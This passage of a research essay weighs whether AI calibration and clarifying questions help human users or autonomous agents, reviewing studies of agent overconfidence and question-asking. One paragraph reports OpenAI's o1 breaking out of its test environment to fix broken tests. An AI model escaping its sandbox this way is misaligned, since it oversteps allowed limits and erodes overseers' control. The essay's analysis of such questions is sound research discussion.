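Gwern's other reason is that a system gives better answers if it can choose what to do while learning and thinking. He cites a simple learning problem in which the number of examples a system needs to get its error down to *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε* if it takes examples as they come, but to log(1/*ε*) if it picks its own. Suppose the shop charges twice only when the bank takes longer than some exact time to reply, between zero and ten seconds. A model that only reads the logs has to wait for payments that happen to fall near the limit, and it needs on the order of a hundred payments to place the limit within 1% of the range. A model that can set the delay in a test copy of the shop can try five seconds, see which half contains the limit, and keep halving the range. It needs seven tests,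 because 2⁷ is 128.

But the programmer could run those seven tests herself. The model only has to choose them, which makes this a case of assistance. Much of what Gwern counts as action also happens inside the computation, such as deciding which parts of an input to focus on or how long to work on a hard question. A chatbot can do all of that while its user makes every decision that affects the world. The argument is stronger where learning takes more trials than a person could supervise. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

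Large language models gained much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing what to read. This weakens Gwern's claim that a system has to act to answer well. But the same models support the critics' broader point, because a model built only to predict text turned out to hold much of what an agent needs. Gwern later added that he had thought the danger of a tool containing an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early model trained this way, could imitate agents.

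Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing but talk, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and plans far enough ahead for exploring to be worthwhile. He admits that such systems are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. The proof gives a reason to expect that a good agent will make a good assistant, which fits what Thinking Machines Lab reported about Inkling 2 Small, but training a good assistant could still produce a poor agent. On whether better assistants make better agents, Gwern says only that an agent benefits from being a better tool because it understands its surroundings better.

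### Delay and relative gains

A skill that serves both uses may not serve them equally. In the earlier example of 100 units of effort, suppose each unit spent on assistance advances agents half as much as a unit spent on agents. The original split then gives agents 60 plus half of 40, or 80 units of progress, and the even split gives them 50 plus half of 50, or 75. Autonomy still arrives later, but the delay is shorter than it would be without transfer. Total effort now needs to grow by only about 7%, instead of 20%, for agents to get back to 80. Transfer and new investment together could easily erase the delay, which is the strongest version of Greenblatt's case. If transfer were complete, moving effort from agents to assistance would cause no delay at all.

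Assistance can still gain on autonomy without autonomy slowing down. If work on agents also advances assistance at half the rate, assistance makes 70 units of progress under the original split and 80 under the even split, which takes 7% more effort in total. Agents make 80 units of progress under either split.

Stronger claims about agency do not close this gap. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was already acting on a computer, so the episode is evidence about models that developers train on hard problems and allow to act. It is little evidence about the effects of training a model in explanation or timing.

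Rules about how people use AI also don't show that the skills that help people can be advanced without strengthening autonomous systems. *Keep The Future Human* proposes that even general and powerful systems should keep people centrally involved and leave the key decisions to them. Such a rule could keep AI in an assisting role for as long as people followed it, but the underlying model would be just as capable.

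The case for transfer to autonomous systems is weakest for skills that produce nothing an agent can reuse. A probability, a completed request, a checkable record and an understanding of the user's aims all remain useful after the conversation ends. Real-time turn-taking produces nothing reusable, though robots and automated sales calls already use it. Thinking Machines Lab also says its interaction model has a direct sense of elapsed time, which could help an agent notice that a test has hung.

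Fitting an explanation to a particular listener is another skill that transfers poorly to autonomous work. The programmer and the shop's owner need different accounts of the same fault, and an agent repairing the code overnight needs neither. Douglas also suggested tests of how emotionally healthy or toxic a model is for its users, and an agent working alone would probably gain little from doing well on them. But these skills are probably a small part of what makes an assistant useful, since a programmer with a broken checkout will care more about a correct diagnosis than a well-timed one.

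That creates a problem for the benchmarks that Douglas proposed. If a benchmark scores *A*, the success rate of a person working with the model, a developer can raise the score by building a more capable model, as Greenblatt would predict. Scoring the difference between *A* and *U*, the model's unsupervised success rate, would remove that shortcut but also reward models for being bad at working alone. On that measure, the small Llama model in *ChatBench* would probably have beaten GPT-4o, because people improved on its solo answers more often than they did worse, but few customers would choose the weaker model for that reason.

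## Who gains when a model knows how likely it is to be right

The argument that calibration strengthens agents assumes that an agent is less confident about the steps it is about to get wrong. Researchers have tested this, and also whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's confidence. The gains for both agents and people are smaller than expected in theory.

### How researchers measure calibration

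A researcher measuring calibration collects many predictions, each with a stated probability of being right, and checks which ones were right. She sorts them into bins by stated confidence, usually ten of equal width, and in each bin compares the average confidence with the share that were right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

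ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

N is the total number of predictions and nₖ is the number in bin k. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 checkout faults. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 diagnoses, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. The first bin has a gap of 20 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

This model is right 65 times in 100. If it gave every diagnosis 65% confidence, its ECE would fall to zero, but the programmer couldn't tell which diagnoses to trust. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability called discrimination. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance,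 and 1 is perfect. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score 1 but still be badly calibrated.

A developer can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the model's confidence, for example by treating every 90% as 70%. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't improve discrimination.

### One threshold for a person and an agent

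In the earlier checkout example, deploying a fix pays only when *p*, its chance of being right, is above 0.8. If we count the $1,000 saving as 1, the $4,000 loss as −4 and handing the job back as 0, deploying is worth 5*p* − 4 on average. A model that states 90% confidence in fixes of this kind but is right 60% of the time will calculate that deploying is worth 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, when the real value is 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1.0. Its reasoning is sound, but it makes a bad decision because its estimate of *p* is too high.

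The rule is the same no matter who deploys the fix. A programmer who reads "90%" and has no other evidence will deploy it and lose 1.0 on average, and so will an agent working alone. If the model had stated 60%, neither would have deployed it.

The programmer may have evidence that the agent lacks. She may remember, for example, that the bank changed its timeout last week. If that clue is twice as likely when the diagnosis is right as when it is wrong, it raises a calibrated 70% to about 82%, and she can go ahead. An agent would have to find the clue itself, by running a test or searching the bank's announcements. Handing the job back is worth 0 only if somebody is there to take it.

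Calibration without discrimination only prevents losses. Suppose 60 of 100 fixes are right, each right fix is worth 1 and each wrong one loses 4. Deploying them all is worth 60 − 160, or −100. A model that gives every fix a 60% chance of being right deploys none, for a total of 0. A model that can also discriminate might give 40 of the fixes a 95% chance, deploy those and hand back the other 60. If 38 of the 40 are right, the gain is 38 − 8, or 30.

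### Agents that overestimate their chances

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts. Each paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, so accepting made sense when a model was more than 50% confident it would succeed. They chose the contracts so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

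The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Even after failing half of the past contracts they could see, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at ranking tasks by its chance of success. Turning down contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the profit must have come from an ability to rank tasks that the model already had but had wasted by accepting too many contracts. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it became more cautious without becoming well calibrated.

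Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 software repair tasks and asked each model to re-estimate its chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. The researchers had expected predictions to improve as models got further into a task. Models with extended reasoning predicted their success no better than models without it.

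*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to attempt harder software repairs and another, running on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. The first agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. The second could read the code but not run it, and it gave estimates before the work began, at three points along the way and after seeing the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

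| Model | Tasks solved | Overestimate before work began | Overestimate on the finished patch | Overestimate after looking for bugs | AUROC on the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro overestimated most, predicting 77% success on finished patches and achieving 22%. The near-chance discrimination in the last column is a more serious problem than the overestimates, because recalibration can do little to make such estimates useful. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model looked for bugs. But a rescaled model that cannot tell good patches from bad ones will give most of them an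 estimate near 35%, and under the 80% rule it will deploy almost nothing.

Looking for bugs lowered the other two models' confidence more on failing patches than on working ones, so their confidence may have become a better signal of whether a patch works. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and its estimates fell on 97% of the tasks. If anything, they fell slightly further on the tasks that succeeded. An agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned tasks it was going to complete as well as ones it was going to fail.

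### Why confidence halfway through a task means little

Research tasks show the same problem and suggest a reason for it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% but the success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.46. None of the signals they tried, including measures computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the final step, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85.

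Li and colleagues attribute the gap to agents changing direction. In one run, the question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. By its fourth search, which combined the ambassador and Nobel clues and led to the right man, its confidence had fallen to 55%. The early confidence was about searches the agent later dropped, so it contained little information about the answer. A rule that stopped the agent at low confidence would have ended a successful run. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three question sets to search for answers to, 87% of runs included at least one detectable change of direction.

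Li and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to use its confidence. In one, the agent pauses and rethinks whenever its confidence drops during the run. In the other, it finishes and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate on all three question sets with both models tested, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt. This suggests waiting until the end of a run to act on confidence. No person takes part, so here knowing how likely it is to be right directly helps a model succeed without supervision.

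It worked even though the final confidence was still inflated. About 62% of the runs failed. Treating every run below 80% confidence as a failure caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs had failed. Those averages imply that only about half of the runs with 80% confidence or more were right, so an agent that applied the 80% rule to the raw numbers would still lose heavily. A restart uses only time and computing power, so it is enough for confidence to rank the runs well, but deploying a payment fix also requires the confidence number itself to be accurate.

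Confidence estimates made halfway through a task were more informative on command-line tasks, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands leave lasting changes, so agents switch direction less and early steps matter more. Estimates made at the end had AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.87, far above what Kaddour and colleagues found on finished patches. The studies used different models and tasks, but the gap probably arose partly because the command-line agents could see the results of running commands, while the patch reviewers could only read.

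### Better forecasts and the same success rate

A developer who wants a better forecast can add a separate predictor without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* with a small statistical model that combines 48 measurements from a finished run into one probability. The measurements include how sure the agent was of its words at the first and last steps and how much that varied in between.

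The agents' own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The best version of the predictor cut these to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.03. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Such a large drop in ECE with so little gain in AUROC is what one would expect if the predictor had mainly learned that most attempts fail. The predictor judges a run after it has ended, so it improves the forecast without changing the agent's answers.

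Training the agent itself is more relevant to transfer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded each statement according to how the whole task turned out. The reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 80% earns 0.48.

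On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from the model learning that it usually fails. The model also got slightly better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

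On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, task success rose from 15% to 26%. The training rewarded both success and accurate confidence, so the result doesn't show that calibration caused the rise, especially since the same combined reward left success flat on ALFWorld.

The training mostly taught the agent which tasks it would fail. On ALFWorld, it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That limits what the agent can do alone, because deciding whether to start again requires judging the attempt. Knowing from the first step that a task is probably hopeless is most useful when a programmer is there to take it over. On TextWorld, there was some sign that training can teach an agent to tell good attempts from bad ones, but only in the first few steps.

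Better calibration has therefore improved forecasts much more reliably than it has improved results. When results did improve, the agent could do something other than continue, such as decline the contract or start again. The experiments used models from 2026 and earlier, several of them small, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### What people do with a model's confidence

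In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 paper on how people use AI advice, participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low. The difference was consistent but small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. An AI system that overstates its certainty can therefore make people overconfident too.

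It is much less clear whether seeing a model's confidence makes people more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

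No display reliably improved accuracy. Shading doubtful words made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. The other two displays left agreement unchanged but made people less sure of their own answers. Scores for each step were meant to prompt checking, but they also led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer links.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's real uncertainty scores, including cases where it was confident and wrong. The experiment therefore tested the effect of showing people the kind of confidence that models actually produce, and it provides little evidence about well-calibrated confidence. The questions may also have been too hard for anyone to benefit. Earlier studies they review, mostly on AI systems that sort cases into categories, found that showing uncertainty can reduce over-reliance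 and improve joint performance. The phrase "I'm not sure, but..." also did more to stop people relying on wrong answers than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

Calibrated advice helped people in an experiment by Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether 160 strangers were over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an AI system's probability estimate. The researchers had chosen photographs for which these estimates were calibrated, and told participants so. The system raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65%.

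The experiment does not show how much of that gain is due to calibration, because no participant saw an equally accurate system with inflated confidence. Of the participants who had the system, 68% did worse than they would have done by simply following its advice. The radiologists who overrode a confident diagnostic tool made a similar mistake.

Caplin and colleagues traced part of the waste to people misjudging their own accuracy. Almost 80% of participants overestimated their accuracy, and the average overestimate was about 11 points. Between two people of equal ability, the one who was better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 1.4 points more from the system. People of low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. In a simulation where everyone judged their own ability correctly, the system narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 61%, compared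 with 34% in reality.

Better self-knowledge did not measurably change the accuracy of people working without the system. It helped only when people had other advice to defer to, the same pattern as in agents, because knowing they are probably wrong is no use to people who have no alternative.

### How asymmetric calibration is

When a model is in use, calibration doesn't favor either assistance or autonomous operation by much. The decision rule is the same for both, and the best experimental gains in each case come from using the model's confidence to decide when to switch to an alternative. The evidence that agents benefit is in one way more direct, because restarting on low confidence raised their accuracy by a known mechanism, while the experiments on people either found no reliable gain or didn't separate the effect of calibration from the benefit of having good advice at all.

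This skill helps people modestly more than autonomous systems, because people have better alternatives when the model is unsure. A programmer who takes over a doubtful repair may know things the model does not, whereas an agent that retries may fail in the same way again. A model that knows its limits is therefore especially valuable where a person can take over or answer a question. But, like the Scientist AI guardrail, it also lets a company leave the agent alone for longer.

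The claim that calibration can be advanced for people alone has more support if calibration on single answers does not carry over to long tasks, and there are reasons to think it often does not. The agent in the earlier example gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time. Its correct confidence at every step is 95%, yet it finishes only 36% of its tasks if it cannot repair mistakes. If it can repair them, or change direction as the research agents did, multiplying the step probabilities gives too low an estimate. To estimate its chance of finishing, a model has to account for how errors build up and how well it recovers, and it cannot learn either from short questions.

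Even corrections made to a model's confidence after the fact can work poorly on a different kind of task. Zhang and colleagues fitted a predictor to short factual questions and tested it on other kinds. On questions that need facts from several sources, it did slightly better than a predictor fitted to those questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 against 0.08. On graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 0.30, against 0.10 for a predictor fitted to them. Fitting the predictor to seven sets of questions together worked better. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, the resulting predictor beat one fitted to GAIA itself.

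This is indirect evidence. A direct test would train a model's confidence on single answers only, then measure its forecasts halfway through long tasks. If the training improved those forecasts only slightly, a developer could give a programmer better-calibrated diagnoses without much improving an agent's forecasts during a repair. The agent might still benefit at the end, when it decides whether to deploy or try again.

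Developers already training agents on long tasks could easily close such a gap by adding Hathidara's method, which takes its training signal from the success or failure of attempts they have to run anyway.

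## Who gains when a model asks clarifying questions

A calibrated model that is unsure of its answer can return the task to the user. If it is unsure what the user wants, it can ask instead, and the reply may be all it needs to finish the task alone. So a skill that seems to require a person could also make that person less necessary, depending largely on when the model asks.

### When a question is worth asking

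A model should ask a clarifying question when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify interrupting the user. Suppose a programmer working for a shop tells a model to "stop the double charges". She could want only the fault fixed, or also refunds for customers who paid twice, and both readings are equally likely. The model succeeds 80% of the time if it picks the right reading and always fails if it picks the wrong one. If it guesses, it succeeds 40% of the time (0.5 × 80%). If it asks, it succeeds 80% of the time but interrupts her. If she would give up 5 percentage points of success to avoid the interruption, asking is as good for her as a 75% success rate without one. The model should ask unless she would give up more than 40 points to avoid being interrupted.

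Asking helps less as one reading becomes more likely. If the model is rightly 90% sure that the shop wants refunds, guessing succeeds 72% of the time and asking adds only 8 points. Calibration matters because a model that is 90% sure when it should be 50% sure will expect a question to add 8 points when it would add 40. The model may also be able to find the answer without interrupting anyone, for example by reading the shop's refund policy, though this takes time.

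The value of a question also depends on whether the programmer stays. Suppose she watches the model work and notices half of its wrong readings early enough to correct them. Without a question, the success rate is then 40% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80% = 60%. The question therefore adds 20 points to work that she watches and 40 points to work that she leaves alone. But answering takes her little effort while she is at her desk and much more once she has turned to something else. A question is therefore most valuable just before she leaves, when she can still answer easily and nobody will be there later to catch a wrong guess.

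### Asking before the work or during it

If a model asks a programmer about refunds at nine o'clock and then repairs the checkout autonomously until noon, it takes only two minutes of her time. If it also asks at ten which of two fixes she prefers, and at eleven whether the test results look right, she keeps steering the work.

Benchmarks for clarifying questions mostly test questions asked before the work begins. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, a coding agent reads a client's incomplete materials, questions a simulated client until it decides it has enough information, and then builds the software. The benchmark scores the information the agent gathers separately from whether the software passes its tests.

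### Training a model to ask before it starts

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied which missing information matters in software issues, which are written reports of a fault or a wanted change. GPT-5 rewrote 500 real issues with some kinds of information left out. A coding agent that could not ask questions solved 23.7% of 700 of the rewritten versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

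Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values to see which omissions did the most damage. A Shapley value averages how much a piece of information adds to predicted success across different combinations of the other pieces. Information about the error itself, such as a crash message, had the highest value (0.18), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.10) and then the software versions and settings involved. The behaviour the user expected ranked fifth of the six kinds of information (0.06). The margins of error overlap, so the order is only suggestive. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that users most often leave out information that matters less, but the paper gives conflicting figures for which kind is missing most often.

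They then trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions before the agent starts. Rewarding it for the agent's success would have required running the agent on every candidate set of questions, which would have taken too much compute. Instead, they rewarded questions that the issue did not already answer, that were specific to the issue, that the user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information with the highest Shapley values.

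On 250 incomplete issues, the agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full text. With the trained model's questions it solved 36.8%, about the same as with GPT-5's (35.6%), but the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, although the model still asked 2.5 questions per issue.

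Even the full system often asked questions the user could not answer. By the researchers' measure, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of its questions. If the programmer can answer 37% of the time, the question in the refund example is worth 15 points instead of 40.

The model that asked the questions was separate from the agent that wrote the code, and the agent stayed the same throughout, so the 14.4-point gain came entirely from use, not transfer. All of it came in work the agent did alone after it got the answers. If the users had been real, each would have answered about three questions and taken no further part.

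The small model did worse than GPT-5 when noticing what information was missing required a deep understanding of the code. Asking good questions takes some of the same knowledge as writing good fixes, so a developer who wants a model to ask better questions has a reason to make it better at programming.

### Models that ask too much or too little

An agent that can ask at any point must also decide whether a question is worth the interruption. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks of asking: the user must switch attention, work stops until she replies, and too many questions erode her trust. They made 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from tasks in three benchmarks, then ran agents on each one several times to see whether the missing information mattered. They then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about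 the removed information.

The results for three of the models show how much the frequency of clarifying questions varies by model. Success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Runs in which the model asked | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools (MCP-Atlas) | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
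| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking clarifying questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet about 0.8. Agents could reliably infer the missing information in 20 of those 100 tasks, so at least one in six of GPT-5.2's runs included a question it probably didn't need. On software repair, Sonnet hardly asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 went from 10 points behind Sonnet to 12 points ahead. Asking too few questions can therefore be worse for the user than asking too many, which wastes time.

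Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet different things about its user. When told that the user was a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points over the score without questions. When told that a supervisor was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. Each question to the executive therefore added about 40 points, and each of the 142 extra questions to the supervisor added about 19. A model that saves its questions for the important gaps is doing roughly what the calculation recommends, but here Sonnet needed an instruction to do so.

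Better methods for choosing questions can reduce the waste. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that checks whether each candidate question is relevant and still open, then uses the user's answers to choose the next question or stop. With four coding agents, the system identified the necessary questions more accurately than competing methods.

### Gaps that an agent does not notice

An agent can only ask about a gap it has noticed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared gaps in a task's goal, its context (such as which files to use) and its constraints (what the agent may not do). Each gap was either an ambiguity or a complete omission. The study used 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

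Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so the researchers estimated the value of a reply. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This assumes that a reply would supply everything missing and that the agent would then do as well as if it had known from the start, so it probably overestimates the value of asking.

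Success rose from 25.0% to 31.6% when the goal was ambiguous and from 12.5% to 36.6% when it was missing, an estimated average gain of about 15 percentage points. Even 36.6% is far below the 76.5% that the agents achieved on complete tasks, partly because in many runs they never asked a question. For gaps in context, the gain was about 8 points.

The gain was only about 3 points for constraints. With the constraints left out altogether, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full information, and broke an unstated rule every time. If the shop requires the owner's approval for refunds over $500 and nobody has told the agent, it will pay every refund and have no reason to ask. A programmer who knew the rule and was watching could stop it. For gaps of this kind, clarifying questions are a poor substitute for keeping a person involved.

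The harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the model did. On incomplete tasks, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with the other three.

### Questions that follow a failed step

Some gaps only show up once the work has begun. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent use its tools and ask a question when a tool's result suggests something is missing. For example, the agent might look up an order and find two that match.

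They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability that the small model gave to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

The reward is the change in the log probability the model gives to the user's true goal, averaged over the length of the goal so that long goals don't count for more. Without the averaging, if the true goal is a refund and the model gives it a 50% chance before asking and 90% afterwards, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59. Not asking earns zero, and so does a question whose answer doesn't change the probability. A question that leaves the model less sure of the true goal earns a negative reward.

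Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail customer service and tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked about one question in a task of 25 steps. With a larger model that lacked the training, the number of questions more than doubled and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%. In a test with one agent, success rose from about 15% to over 21% as the researchers raised the limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as they raised it further.

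Agents that started out stronger tended to gain more from the answers. The weakest agent gained 1.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two strongest, gained 6.4. The differences are small and come from small sets of tasks, but the pattern makes sense, because knowing what the user wants is of little use to an agent that cannot do it. If the pattern holds, the same skill at asking questions will add more to unsupervised work as agents improve.

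### Losing track of a conversation

Asking throughout a task has another drawback, because models use information less well when it arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them either the whole request at once or an incomplete request that was clarified over a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in conversation, mainly because the models became much less consistent, though their best work also got somewhat worse. Once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover. In the checkout case, a model that assumes at nine o'clock that there will be no refunds might still be building on that assumption after the programmer corrects it.

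*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the drop occurs because the models misjudge what the user means, although they have the necessary ability. It reports that a method for correcting these misjudgments greatly reduced the drop in several models. If this explanation is right, a developer could make models much better at working with people without making them more capable in general. If the models are unreliable, as Laban and Hayashi's account suggests, the remedy is error recovery, which agents also need. The success of Liu and colleagues' method favours their view, but a clearer statement of what the user wants could also help an unreliable model by giving it fewer chances to make mistakes.

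In the meantime, the drop gives developers a reason to collect the answers early and give the agent one complete request. But on the airline tasks, one of Deng and colleagues' agents did slightly better, by less than one task in 50, when it learned the details through questions than when it had them all from the start.

### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these experiments replaced the person with a language model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 answer as the user, with access to the full issue. Pu and colleagues' simulated user told agents to use their judgement about anything the researchers had not removed, and the user in Deng and colleagues' training gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Laban and Hayashi also simulated their conversations, and Huang and colleagues had no user.

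Simulated users always reply immediately, whereas a real programmer may be in a meeting, misremember the refund policy or answer the wrong question. Pu and colleagues' test of the busy executive changed only the agent's instructions and involved no one who was actually busy. The experiments therefore measure the value of an answer much better than the burden of an interruption.

Real users also differ in what they can tell a model. Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that knowledge of the subject, more than coding skill, made people effective with Claude Code, and that experts in the subject recovered more easily from misunderstandings. Users also change their minds, and a question asked at the start cannot uncover preferences they form later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large set of real coding sessions, classified the user as changing the goal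 partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others.

A question can also help the person who answers it. The shop's owner may not have thought about refunds until the model asked, and may then decide to write to the affected customers too. These experiments use simulated users with fixed goals, which can't learn anything from a question, so the experiments miss what may be the benefit of asking that most directly helps people.

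Researchers can check simulated users against real ones. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 developers shared recordings of their sessions with coding agents, read replays in which a simulated user took their place, and judged each of its replies. This tests whether the simulation is realistic, but judging a replay does not interrupt anyone's work.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Data from real use avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign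 that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and that product features, such as a mode for planning before work begins, may affect how often it asks.

Baumann and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the model stopped to ask in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The researchers were surprised that the model asked so much less often than Anthropic had found. The two groups of users differ, and Baumann and colleagues averaged over all tasks, while Anthropic's clearest result concerns the hardest ones. These differences may not explain the whole gap.

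The reasons Claude Code stops are more informative than how often it stops. According to Anthropic, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval in 11%, so nearly half left a decision to the user. It asked for diagnostic information or test results in another 21% and for passwords or access in 12%. An agent with better tools and wider permissions could often avoid these requests. Only 13% of stops were meant to clarify a vague or incomplete request, which is the kind of question most of the experiments study.

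People interrupted the model most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions presumably answered questions the model should have asked. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. If so, asking clarifying questions is a neglected skill that developers may be able to improve with little effort.

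### Whether asking keeps a person involved

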